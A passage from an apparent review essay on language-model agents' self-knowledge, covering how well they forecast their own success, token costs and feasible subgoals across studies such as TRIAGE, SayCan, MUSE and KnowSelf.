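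Variengien also asked models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

The models then had free access to the web and could write code to test their abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out the date its training data ended and concluded that it must have been released later. Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, and longer testing might have changed the models' estimates more.

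An agent that underestimates its overall ability might still correctly rank ten bugs by how likely it is to fix them, but it may turn down all ten or break each repair into needlessly small steps.

This result is in some tension with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. They tested older models, which could explain part of the difference. A model might also underestimate its benchmark scores and still overestimate its chances on the task it is given, because the two estimates need not rely on the same information.

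### Where the estimates come from

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it knows something about itself that an outside observer can't easily learn. They trained one model to predict features of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of what it had actually done. If the first model had only learned a pattern visible from outside, the second should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

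The first model predicted itself better. It also kept predicting accurately after Binder and colleagues trained it further to change its behaviour. But the method worked on simple tasks and failed on more complex ones. Predicting one's behaviour is also different from predicting one's success, because a model may correctly predict which answer it would give without predicting that the answer is wrong.

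There is weaker evidence that models have privileged access to their own chances of success. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that models' difficulty estimates fit other models about as well as themselves. Later work on a different kind of introspection also gives reason for caution. In "concept injection" experiments, researchers plant the internal pattern for a concept in a model and test whether the model detects it. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran such experiments on a wide range of models, judged the results "fairly messy", and attributed much of the apparent introspection to other explanations. Shiller leaves open whether the strongest models are different, because outside researchers can't examine their internals.

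Consistency is a more modest source of information. If a model leans heavily towards one answer, it is more likely to be right than if it is torn between four. Yax and colleagues separated this signal from real knowledge of accuracy. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency depends only on how concentrated its probabilities are:

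consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. A model that gives each of four options 25 per cent has a consistency of 0. If it gives 97 per cent to one option and 1 per cent to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy is only 1 per cent if the favoured option is wrong.

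Yax and colleagues trained their ten models to predict their own accuracy before answering, using a small added output as Kadavath and colleagues had done. On topics outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73. Some of the improvement over the earlier correlation of 0.04 may come from reading the estimate off the added output instead of asking for it in words.

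Across all the models and datasets, the trained estimates followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

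Yax and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can predict its own success. It can assess how certain it is of its answer, which works for any question. It can also learn from its record which topics it is good and bad at, much as an outside observer would, but this applies only to similar questions.

Models are poor at predicting failure on questions where they consistently give the same wrong answer. On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was close to zero. Yet its estimates of its own accuracy never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing, and were often far higher. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors on its own, because it can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. A coding agent that would write the same faulty repair every time might therefore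 rate itself a safe choice for the job.

It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. The ten models were small and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. On a long task, an agent has many chances to make mistakes that don't come from a false belief. Consistency is also harder to define when there is no short list of possible answers.

Variengien suggests that a model's view of its abilities comes more from descriptions of earlier models in its training data than from its own behaviour, even though developers train it on millions of attempts at very hard tasks. This would explain why recent models underestimate their abilities, since most of the writing about AI in their training data describes weaker systems. It would also explain why learning their training date changed their estimates more than testing themselves did.

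The models' time forecasts also seem to rely on what people have written, in this case about human work. In about 4,100 short sessions, the researchers asked Fable and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models' estimates for people were three to four times longer than for themselves. Minor changes in wording, such as a different verb, moved the estimates by about 10 per cent or less. For one large program, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human expert, or about two years of full-time work.

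Neither model predicted that it would finish short tasks faster than a person, but both predicted that they would finish the longest ones roughly ten times as fast. Their forecasts were also furthest above the actual times on short tasks. The models may have started from how long a person would take and then adjusted too little for their own speed, which would explain both patterns. This is a guess, because the models listed only the technical steps in the work when the researchers asked for their reasons.

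Yax and colleagues attribute models' overconfidence about particular tasks partly to training and tests that reward a model for always giving an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise argues that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting doubt. A model that has learned to answer confidently may also answer confidently when asked how likely it is to succeed at a task.

### Tests that do not ask for an estimate

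A model can draw its description of itself from its training text, so a good description is weak evidence that the model can sense its own confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models' behavior instead of relying on self-reports. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't state a probability. Psychologists let an animal skip trials and see whether it skips the ones it would have failed.

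In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong. In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that it has already answered a question wrongly and must give a different answer without seeing its first one. To do well, it has to work out what it would have said the first time.

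*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a possible source of a signal for the Delegate Game. When a model chooses between options A to D, the probability it gives each letter predicts fairly well whether that letter is right. The model has no direct access to these probabilities, but it may have access to an internal signal that correlates with them.

The results suggest that some models have a weak ability to predict their own success. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports that leading models released since early 2024 show some of this ability, while older and smaller ones don't. An analysis of the models' output probabilities also points to an internal signal that they could be using. But the ability depends on the setting, and models often rely on rules of thumb instead. For example, a model can do quite well at the Delegate Game by handing over every question that looks difficult,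 without using any signal about itself.

The internal signal was much more robust when a model had to recognise an answer than when it had to recall one. Recognising the right answer in a list is common in tests of language models but rare in an agent's work. A coding agent usually has to write a fix without a list of options, so the signal it has when planning is probably the weaker one found for recall.

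## Deciding which tasks to attempt and what to spend

Two experiments have tested how well language models choose tasks and divide a budget when they rely on their own forecasts. One offered models a series of jobs and let them learn from the results. The other made them divide a budget among about thirty problems before starting any.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues told language models that they were software contractors and that their goal was to maximise profit. Each model was offered nine Python tasks from BigCodeBench, one at a time. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had one attempt, earning one dollar if its code passed every test and losing one dollar if it didn't. It then learned whether its code had worked. The whole exchange stayed in the conversation, so the model could use earlier offers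 and results when deciding on later ones.

The researchers collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit those two. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks it was offered were within its ability. A model that accepted every task would break even on average, and one that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

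This way of choosing tasks left out every task that some models could do and others couldn't. A model could therefore do well with a general sense of which tasks are hard, without knowing its own strengths. Deciding what to attempt should also have been easier than in a real backlog, which has more borderline cases.

The models were warned in their instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, but all of them remained overconfident. On the ninth offer, their average forecast was still above 50 per cent.

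Their behaviour changed more than their forecasts did. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and its profit rose. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half the contracts, which is the right number. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end.

These models had barely improved at telling which tasks they could do. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not rise, and the others' rose only slightly. The models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

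A made-up example shows how this can happen. A model is offered ten tasks and can do five of them. It earns a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. It estimates a 92 per cent chance of success on five tasks, four of which it can do, and 84 per cent on the other five, one of which it can do. It accepts anything above 80 per cent, so it takes all ten and breaks even. After some failures it lowers every estimate by six points, to 86 and 78. Now it accepts only the five higher-rated tasks, succeeds at four and makes three dollars. Its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed, and its average forecast across all ten is 82 per cent, still well above its true success rate of 50 per cent.

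Barkan and colleagues explain the real results similarly. The models accepted a task only when they estimated a high chance of success, so a small drop in their estimates pushed many tasks below the cut-off.

### Sensible choices from bad estimates

The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. To test this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time, and found the cut-off that best separated the offers it accepted from those it declined. Then they worked out what each cut-off implied about the value the model placed on money. If a model with w dollars has a cut-off of p, it should be indifferent between accepting and declining an offer with exactly that chance of success:

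p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u(w) is the utility of having w dollars. Suppose a model with no profit so far has a cut-off of 80 per cent. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then u(−1) must be −4, so losing a dollar lowers the model's utility four times as much as gaining one raises it. Every model was risk-averse, whether it had made or lost money so far.

The models' utility also rose with their wealth, which Barkan and colleagues count as a second sign of rationality. This adds little evidence beyond the first, because the equation makes utility rise with wealth for any cut-offs between 0 and 100 per cent. "Rational" here means that a model consistently acted on its stated estimates, not that it had the best cut-off for making money.

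A model that maximised expected profit, as instructed, would have accepted every task it rated above 50 per cent. With such inflated estimates, it would probably have accepted far too many. The models' caution therefore offset some of their overconfidence. Most of their remaining losses came from the estimates, which were too high and did not separate the two kinds of task well enough. Sonnet 3.5 accepted the right number of contracts but chose some of the wrong ones.

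The models may have been keeping their decisions consistent with the estimates they had just given, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Google DeepMind, 2026) makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Researchers altered the internal signals that carry a model's confidence. The model declined to answer less often when they strengthened the signals and more often when they weakened them. The confidence a model stated in a separate run also predicted when it would decline.

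Barkan and colleagues never varied the stakes, so their experiment can't show whether models become more careful when the penalty for failure is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. Under these rules, a model should answer only when its confidence is above a cut-off that rises with the penalty. The cut-off is 50 per cent for a 1-point penalty and 91 per cent for a 10-point penalty.

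The ten models' choices mostly fitted this rule for penalties up to 5. At penalties of 10 and above, the models kept answering almost every question, so their choices fitted the rule much less closely. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5-mini followed the rule only 26 per cent of the time at these penalties. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. But when the researchers applied the rule for them, using the models' stated confidence, every model's score on those questions improved.

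The good fit at low penalties may not mean much, since a confident model that always answers will follow the rule most of the time anyway. Unlike the contractors, these models stated their confidence alongside an answer and received no feedback on their results. Even so, an agent that chooses sensibly when a mistake costs a dollar may not become more careful when a mistake could delete a customer's data.

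### One plan for thirty problems

In the contract experiment, accepting one task never reduced the time or money left for another. When tasks share a budget, the agent also has to know how much of it each task will use. In TRIAGE, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this with 20 models. They ran ten of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 30 configurations. The problems covered competition maths, science, coding and specialist knowledge.

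Each model first answered all 1,299 problems separately, and the researchers recorded which answers were right and how many tokens each one took. They then divided the problems into 45 pools of about 30. In the main test, the budget for a pool was half the tokens the model had used on the whole pool. The model wrote its ordered plan, allotting tokens to each problem, without seeing its own record. Every problem was worth one point, because higher values for harder problems would have revealed their difficulty.

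Al Nazi and Roy Dipta did not run the plans. They scored them against the records in two ways:

- With *advisory* allocations, each problem uses the tokens it took the first time, whatever the plan allowed for it.
- With *binding* allocations, each problem uses up its whole allocation. It earns a point only if the recorded answer was right and the allocation covers the recorded cost.

In both cases, scoring stops at the first problem that the remaining budget can't cover.

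The best possible plan is the solution to a *knapsack problem*, in which one fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. Let vᵢ be the points for problem i, cᵢ its recorded cost and B the budget. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't, and let xᵢ be 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. An *oracle* that knows the records would choose the plan to

maximise Σ vᵢyᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

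When every problem is worth the same, choosing which ones to attempt is easy. The oracle discards the problems the model can't solve and selects from the rest, starting with those that use the least of the budget, until the budget runs out.

The efficiency ratio compares a plan with the oracle and with the average of 1,000 random orderings:

efficiency = (plan's points − random average) / (oracle's points − random average)

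A plan scores 1 if it is as good as the oracle's and 0 if it is no better than a random order. Suppose a coding agent has 5,000 tokens for four repairs. It would need 1,000 tokens to finish repair A, 2,000 for B and 4,000 for D. It would use 3,000 on repair C and fail. The oracle can finish two repairs, and the average across all 24 orders is 1.25 repairs. The agent plans to do A with 1,500 tokens, then B with 1,000, then D with 2,500.

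| How the plan is scored | A (needs 1,000) | B (needs 2,000) | D (needs 4,000) | Repairs finished | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory allocations | finished | finished | budget too low | 2 | 1 |
| Binding allocations | gets 1,500, finished | gets 1,000, fails | gets 2,500, fails | 1 | −0.33 |
| Binding, but each repair gets its true cost plus 20% | gets 1,200, finished | gets 2,400, finished | budget too low | 2 | 1 |

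The agent chose the right repairs and put them in a good order, so its plan is perfect if the token allocations are only advisory. If they are hard limits, the agent can't finish repair B, because B takes twice as many tokens as the agent expected.

Across all configurations and subjects, plans with advisory allocations had an average efficiency of 0.10 and missed about half of the oracle's points. Plans with binding allocations had an average efficiency of −0.60 and missed 88 per cent of the points.

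An efficiency of 0.10 is only slightly better than a random order, but the models did have some ability to pick problems they could solve. With advisory allocations, they could solve about 40 per cent of the problems that their plans reached and about a quarter of those the plans left out. The plans also listed many problems that they did not reach before the budget ran out.

Some of the loss came from needless caution. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also tried a budget large enough for the whole pool. With advisory allocations, a model could then get every available point by listing all the problems, which takes no self-knowledge. The plans still missed 29 per cent of those points because they left out problems that the models could solve, which is the opposite of the contractors' usual mistake.

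The models were also weak at spotting impossible tasks. In another test, the researchers replaced between a quarter and all of the science questions in a pool with questions that had no answer. On average, 62.5 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the models planned to spend 51 per cent of their tokens on them.

### Predicting cost is a separate skill

The score of −0.60 doesn't show that the model's allocations were worse than random ones, because the random orderings are scored using only the recorded costs, even when the model's allocations bind. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made a fairer comparison by rescoring 1,143 of the plans with different allocations while keeping the same problems, order and total budget.

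| Allocations | Efficiency | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 | 0% |
| An equal share for each listed problem, binding | −0.13 | 57% |
| Recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 | 89% |
| The model's own, advisory | 0.21 | 100% |

The first and last figures differ from the overall averages because they come from a single set of plans, excluding the empty ones. Allocations based on the true costs recovered 89 per cent of the gap. The models would have done better if they had ignored their own cost estimates and split the budget equally. They gave too few tokens to 80 per cent of the problems they listed, typically only a quarter of what those problems needed.

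The instructions may have contributed to this. The models were asked to estimate the tokens needed to solve each problem, but weren't told that a problem would fail if it went over the estimate. A planner that knew this would have added a margin, because without one even a good forecaster would fall slightly short on about half the problems. But the models' estimates were much too low, and chance variation can't explain that. When the models solved the same problem again, the number of tokens used typically varied by only 13 per cent.

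The estimates also couldn't total more than the budget, so a model that listed many problems had to trim its estimates. This can't be the main cause either, because the plans with binding allocations still missed 82 per cent of the points with the full budget, which was large enough to fit accurate estimates for every problem.

To separate errors about token use from errors about success, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made new pools for ten of the configurations, using only problems that each configuration had already solved. With binding allocations, efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 pools, with a median of −1.69. The typical allocation covered 48 per cent of the tokens needed. Given two problems, the models put the one that needed fewer tokens first only 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

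That median is lower than the −0.92 for the same configurations on ordinary pools, but this probably doesn't mean the configurations planned worse. A random order does well when every problem is solvable, so a plan that finishes almost nothing scores further below it.

An agent can therefore correctly predict that it will fix a bug and still be badly wrong about the cost. Coding agents show the same weakness. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to inspect each of 500 software repairs and predict how many tokens they would use on it. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and all eight models predicted too few. Knowing how hard programmers consider a repair doesn't solve this problem, because their ratings were only weakly related to the tokens that the agents used. Some repairs rated at under 15 minutes used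 more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour.

Token use is still related to success. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on repairs that none of them could do than on repairs that all of them could do. An agent that wrongly accepts a task may therefore use more of its budget on it than on an average success. Estimating also uses tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to predict how many a repair would take as they used on the repair itself, whereas GPT-5.2 used less than 6 per cent as many on the prediction as on the repair.

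The rescoring in TRIAGE is only partial evidence for functional coupling. It shows that, if allocations were binding, the same plans would score higher with better estimates of the resources each problem requires. But nobody gave the models the true requirements and asked them to plan again. They might have chosen different problems and gained more, or used the information badly.

### Plans without feedback

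A real agent rarely has to commit to a whole plan before it starts. If its first repair takes four times as many tokens as it expected, it can drop some of the other repairs. TRIAGE doesn't allow this, so its scores may be a poor guide to how agents perform in practice.

This objection is strongest for estimates of the resources a task will use, because much of the relevant information appears only once the work has begun. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program on records of past runs to forecast how many tokens an agent would use. Before GPT-5.4 started a software repair, its forecasts were off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the program's by 144,000. Once the work was under way, the average error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 126,000 for the model and 80,000 for the program. So even good records of the agent's past work would not have improved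 its initial forecasts much.

A good planner would allow for this uncertainty, but models are too sure of their cost estimates. On tasks that Ouyang and colleagues ran repeatedly, the models' ranges should have contained the true cost 90 per cent of the time, but the ranges given at the start of a task did so only 53 per cent of the time.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta reply that feedback would mix the ability to make a plan with the ability to revise it. One has to measure the original plan first to find out what revision adds. They also argue that real systems commit resources before they see results. In Anthropic's research agent, a lead agent works out a strategy and then starts several sub-agents in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta add that the lead agent waits for a batch of sub-agents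 to finish before it continues. They also cite SWE-agent, which repairs software under a spending limit for each issue and submits whatever it has done when the money runs out.

The first reply is a good reason to design the test this way, but it doesn't show that an agent with a poor first plan will get a poor result. The examples are also less demanding than TRIAGE, because a lead agent can change its approach after each batch and SWE-agent does not set its own spending limit.

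Scoring against old records may also mislead because a model that knows its allocation might work more briefly. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by telling three models their allocations and having them solve problems again. All three got more answers right than before, but they stayed within the allocation on only 6 to 37 per cent of the problems.

In another small test, the same three models could revise their plans after each problem. Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 earned more points than with a fixed plan, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 7.5 to 6. Replanning used about three times as many tokens as solving the problems, and the researchers did not count those tokens against the budget. The test used only two pools of maths problems per model, too few to show whether replanning is worth the extra tokens.

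*R³-Bench* (2026) provides better evidence because it has models actually solve six problems under one shared token budget. Even though the models could see their own work as it progressed, three of the six tested would have scored higher by splitting the budget equally when it was moderately tight and they had no tools. When the budget was very tight, models missed problems they could have solved mostly because they had used the tokens on other problems. When it was moderately tight, they more often stopped after making partial progress.

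Feedback should help most with errors that are the same for every task. If an agent's first repairs take four times as many tokens as it planned, it can multiply its other estimates by four. The contractors that learned to accept fewer jobs made a similar correction. But multiplying all the estimates by four doesn't change their order, so an agent that has ranked its repairs badly will still start with the wrong ones.

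## Choosing subgoals within reach

In the experiments so far, somebody else wrote the tasks and the agent chose among them. On a long job, the agent has to propose its own next steps, and the most useful step may be one it can't carry out.

### Weighing usefulness against feasibility

SayCan, a robot control system from 2022, scores every possible step twice. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a set of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. When the robot receives an instruction, a language model scores how likely each skill is to be a useful next step. A separate network, called a value function, looks at the robot's camera image and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the current position. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

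score = chance that the skill is a useful next step × chance that it succeeds now

It then adds that skill to the list of completed steps and scores every skill again, until "done" gets the highest score. If a failed skill achieves nothing, the product is the chance that the skill moves the job forward.

Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

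| Possible next step | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot chose steps only by usefulness, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. When it multiplies usefulness by the chance of success, it chooses to look for a sponge first. Once it is in front of the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, and that step would then have the highest score.

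An overconfident value function could make the robot choose the wrong step even if it ranked the steps' chances of success correctly. Finding a sponge is half as useful as picking it up, so the robot will choose to find one only if the estimated chance of success is more than twice as high. With estimates of 0.85 for picking up the sponge and 0.95 for finding one, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it hasn't found, because that step scores 0.51 and finding one scores 0.285. Good ranking was enough for an agent picking five repairs of equal value, but when steps differ in usefulness, the sizes of the estimates matter too.

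Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions. Human raters judged that it chose the right steps for 84 per cent of them with the value function and 67 per cent without it. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, such as putting a drink on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. On these, the rates were 64 per cent with the value function and 18 per cent without it. The value function made a difference to only one of the 15 longest jobs.

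Extra reasoning can't explain this gain, but access to camera images might explain much of it. The value function received images of the kitchen, while the language model received only the instruction and the list of earlier steps. Somebody who knew nothing about the robot could also tell from a photograph that there was no sponge to pick up. The estimates also came from a separate trained component, and they didn't always describe the skills that the robot used. The value function came from skills learned by trial and error, whereas the robot could use skills learned by imitation, which succeeded more often. SayCan therefore shows that a planner benefits from information about feasibility, but its planner had no knowledge of its own abilities.

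Some agents do well without explicitly estimating feasibility. *SELFGOAL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had language models build a tree of subgoals and repeatedly select the most useful ones for the current situation. This beat several other methods in an auction, a bargaining game and two other economic games. Moves in these games, such as naming a number or making a bid, are easy to carry out, and the hard part is choosing a good one. A model may also take feasibility into account when asked only about usefulness, for example by ruling out an expensive purchase when money is short.

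### Predicting which plan will work

SayCan checks whether the robot can take the next step, but that step can still lead to a dead end. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) describe a system that estimates whether a whole course of action will succeed. They tested one version on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. Before each action, a language model writes five possible continuations. A separate small network, trained on past runs and their outcomes, estimates each one's chance of success, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-rated continuation.

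In one run, the agent had just picked up a bowl it needed to clean. The network scored two continuations that began by picking up the bowl again at about 0.63 and 0.64, and one that went to the sink at 0.87. Going to the sink was a good choice, but it depended more on keeping track of the task than on knowing the agent's abilities.

MUSE completed 84 per cent of its attempts at 134 new tasks. With the same language model, the earlier method ReAct, which alternates between written reasoning and actions, completed 35 per cent, and Reflexion, which adds written notes on earlier attempts, completed 45 per cent. However, Valiente and Pilly had trained MUSE's acting model on successful runs, and MUSE wrote five continuations before every action. No agent in the comparison had the same training but picked one of its five continuations at random, so the results can't show how much the success estimates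 contributed.

The results after practice suggest that better estimates added little. Each agent had five practice attempts at each new task, during which the researchers updated only part of MUSE's success predictor. The predictor became much better at telling successes from failures (its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.93), but MUSE's success rate rose only from 84 to 90 per cent. Reflexion, which has no success predictor, also gained six points. MUSE keeps the same kind of notes as Reflexion, so the notes alone could account for its improvement. However, MUSE had less room to improve than Reflexion.

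A second version of MUSE, which controls a simulated robot arm, provides a cleaner comparison. Valiente and Pilly started with Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict what will happen. They gave the model an extra output that predicts success, and added a procedure that steers the agent towards states with higher predicted success. After training on ten tasks, both agents had 20 attempts at each of ten new tasks. MUSE solved seven of the new tasks and Dreamer-v3 solved none.

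Here the estimate came from the agent's own model of the world, which is closer to self-knowledge than a score from a separate network. But the added output learned from a success signal that Dreamer-v3 didn't use, and MUSE did extra calculations before every action. Either difference could have produced some of the gain.

### Recognising when a step is too hard

KnowSelf trains a language model to judge whether it can handle the next step. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first had an untrained model try each step of successful runs. If its action was right, they left the step unchanged. If it was wrong but the model corrected it on a second try, they added a marker for reflection. If both tries were wrong, they added a marker for outside knowledge and a relevant piece of advice. They then trained the model on these runs. When the trained agent writes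 one of the markers, it rethinks its action or receives advice. Otherwise it acts at once.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. All four methods involved training the model.

| Method | Actions taken with outside knowledge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, which also learns from failed runs | 0% | 78.4% |
| KnowAgent | 100% | 75.4% |
| WKM | 100% | 77.6% |
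| KnowSelf | 15% | 84.3% |

KnowSelf completed eight more tasks than ETO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 67.1 out of 100 against ETO's 63.9. Part of its advantage may come from the advice itself, which stronger models wrote (GPT-4o) and selected (DeepSeek-V3).

Qiao and colleagues also tested a version of KnowSelf that got advice at every step, and it did worse than the selective version. Extra help can't explain that result, so it is better evidence for self-assessment than MUSE's results. But too much advice can distract a small model, so any agent that received less of it might have done better. Comparing the selective version with one given advice on a random 15 per cent of actions would show whether the agent was choosing the right moments to ask.

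The training labels also go out of date, because they record what the model got wrong before training, and the same training teaches it the correct actions. An agent could therefore learn to ask for advice on steps it can now do unaided. KnowSelf is direct evidence about self-assessment because the agent makes these judgements itself, without a separate network. But it judges only its next action and doesn't estimate whether a distant subgoal is within reach.

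Instructions alone worked much less well than training. When Qiao and colleagues described the three situations to the untrained Llama model and let it choose, it completed 42.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 27.6 per cent for ReAct. The smaller Gemma-2B did slightly worse with these instructions than with ReAct. Better self-assessment does not explain all of the difference between 42.5 per cent and the trained model's 84.3 per cent, because training also taught the model how to do household tasks.

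### Plans that the executor can't carry out

Many systems split the work between a planner, which sets subgoals, and an executor, which carries them out. The planner then needs to know the executor's abilities, even if both are copies of the same model. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to add a symptom to a medical profile and supplies a password. The planner writes a sensible subtask, "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom", but leaves out the password. The executor invents one and the update fails.

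The paper's remedy is to train the planner and executor together. The planner's reward depends partly on how closely the executor's actions match the correct ones, so the planner learns to write subtasks that the executor can complete. The researchers tested this method on two benchmarks for using software tools.

| What they trained and used | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Planner trained, executor left unchanged | 50.3% | 67.5% |
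| Executor trained, planner left unchanged | 53.3% | 73.0% |
| Both trained together | 61.1% | 75.5% |
| The trained executor with no planner | 59.2% | 73.4% |

An executor with a poorly matched planner did worse than a trained executor with no planner. Even the well-matched planner added only about two points, and it used extra computation. Information about feasibility came from measured success during training, and the planner never had to estimate the executor's chances. It may have learned which kinds of subtask work without being able to estimate how likely any of them was to succeed.

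In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Xu and Cheng (2025) found that language models often propose subgoals that sound plausible but are impossible in the environment. A single model that both proposes and checks subgoals tends to be overconfident about them. Their system gives these jobs to separate models and adds a map of how the environment's subgoals depend on one another, so the planner gets much of its help from outside.

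A weak executor limits how much better subgoals can help. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave GPT-5-nano plans based on human experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. The model completed every subgoal in only 38.5 per cent of the plans. The researchers conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. But a plan that suits a person may not suit GPT-5-nano, and a planner that knew the model's weaknesses might have chosen a different route.

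Trying the task first seemed to help. When GPT-5-nano got stuck, it could revise its plan once. The revised plans looked less like the human ones, but the agent completed more of their subgoals. The second plan also gave it more chances to act. Because the agent revises after an actual failure, it doesn't need to predict accurately what it can do. Some systems similarly split a task into smaller parts only after the agent fails at it.

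*Multi²* (2026) also points to execution as the main problem. In its tests on ALFWorld, a planner set subgoals for a separate executor, and bad subgoals caused only 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. These counts depend on what qualifies as a bad subgoal, since a reviewer may well blame the executor for failing at a sensible subgoal it couldn't reach. Still, household subgoals such as finding a cup leave little room for bad planning, so knowing the executor's limits would probably have prevented few of these failures.

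An agent can also misjudge which way of planning suits it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) asked models to choose between four approaches, such as writing the whole plan in advance or searching among alternatives, and found that they did not reliably choose the one that worked best. However, a poor choice could come from misunderstanding the task as much as from a lack of self-knowledge.

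### Asking for help

If no subgoal seems within reach, an agent can ask a person or a stronger model for help. Some of these requests don't involve self-knowledge. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent has to choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, but nobody has told it the deadline. It must judge whether the documents it has found contain enough information to decide, and even an agent that is excellent at choosing suppliers could need to ask.

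Some agents ask for help after a set number of failures. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), a subtask counts as failed if it takes too many steps, and the agent turns to a human after more than three failures in a row. The agent doesn't have to predict whether it will succeed, but it must fail four times before it gets help.

An agent that can foresee failure could hand over sooner. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a weak model should pass an unfinished answer to a stronger one. If the weak model's only alternative is to finish the answer itself, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

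q − γ/L + r/L

Here q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and r is the cost of the weak model's remaining work. Suppose a wrong repair costs $10, handing over costs $1, and finishing the repair with the weak model costs another 50 cents. If the stronger model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the cut-off is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.05, or 85 per cent. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the cut-off falls to 55 per cent. The weak model therefore needs an estimate of the stronger model's chance of success as well as its own.

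Shaikh proves that the better calibrated the success estimates are, the lower the limit on extra losses from bad handovers. A learned component makes these estimates from signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. In a test with two small coding models, handing over partway through an answer gave better results than waiting for the complete answer. Both methods used the same amount of computation, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain, but the gain does depend on the learned component. The estimates also got better at separating successes from failures as the weak model wrote more.

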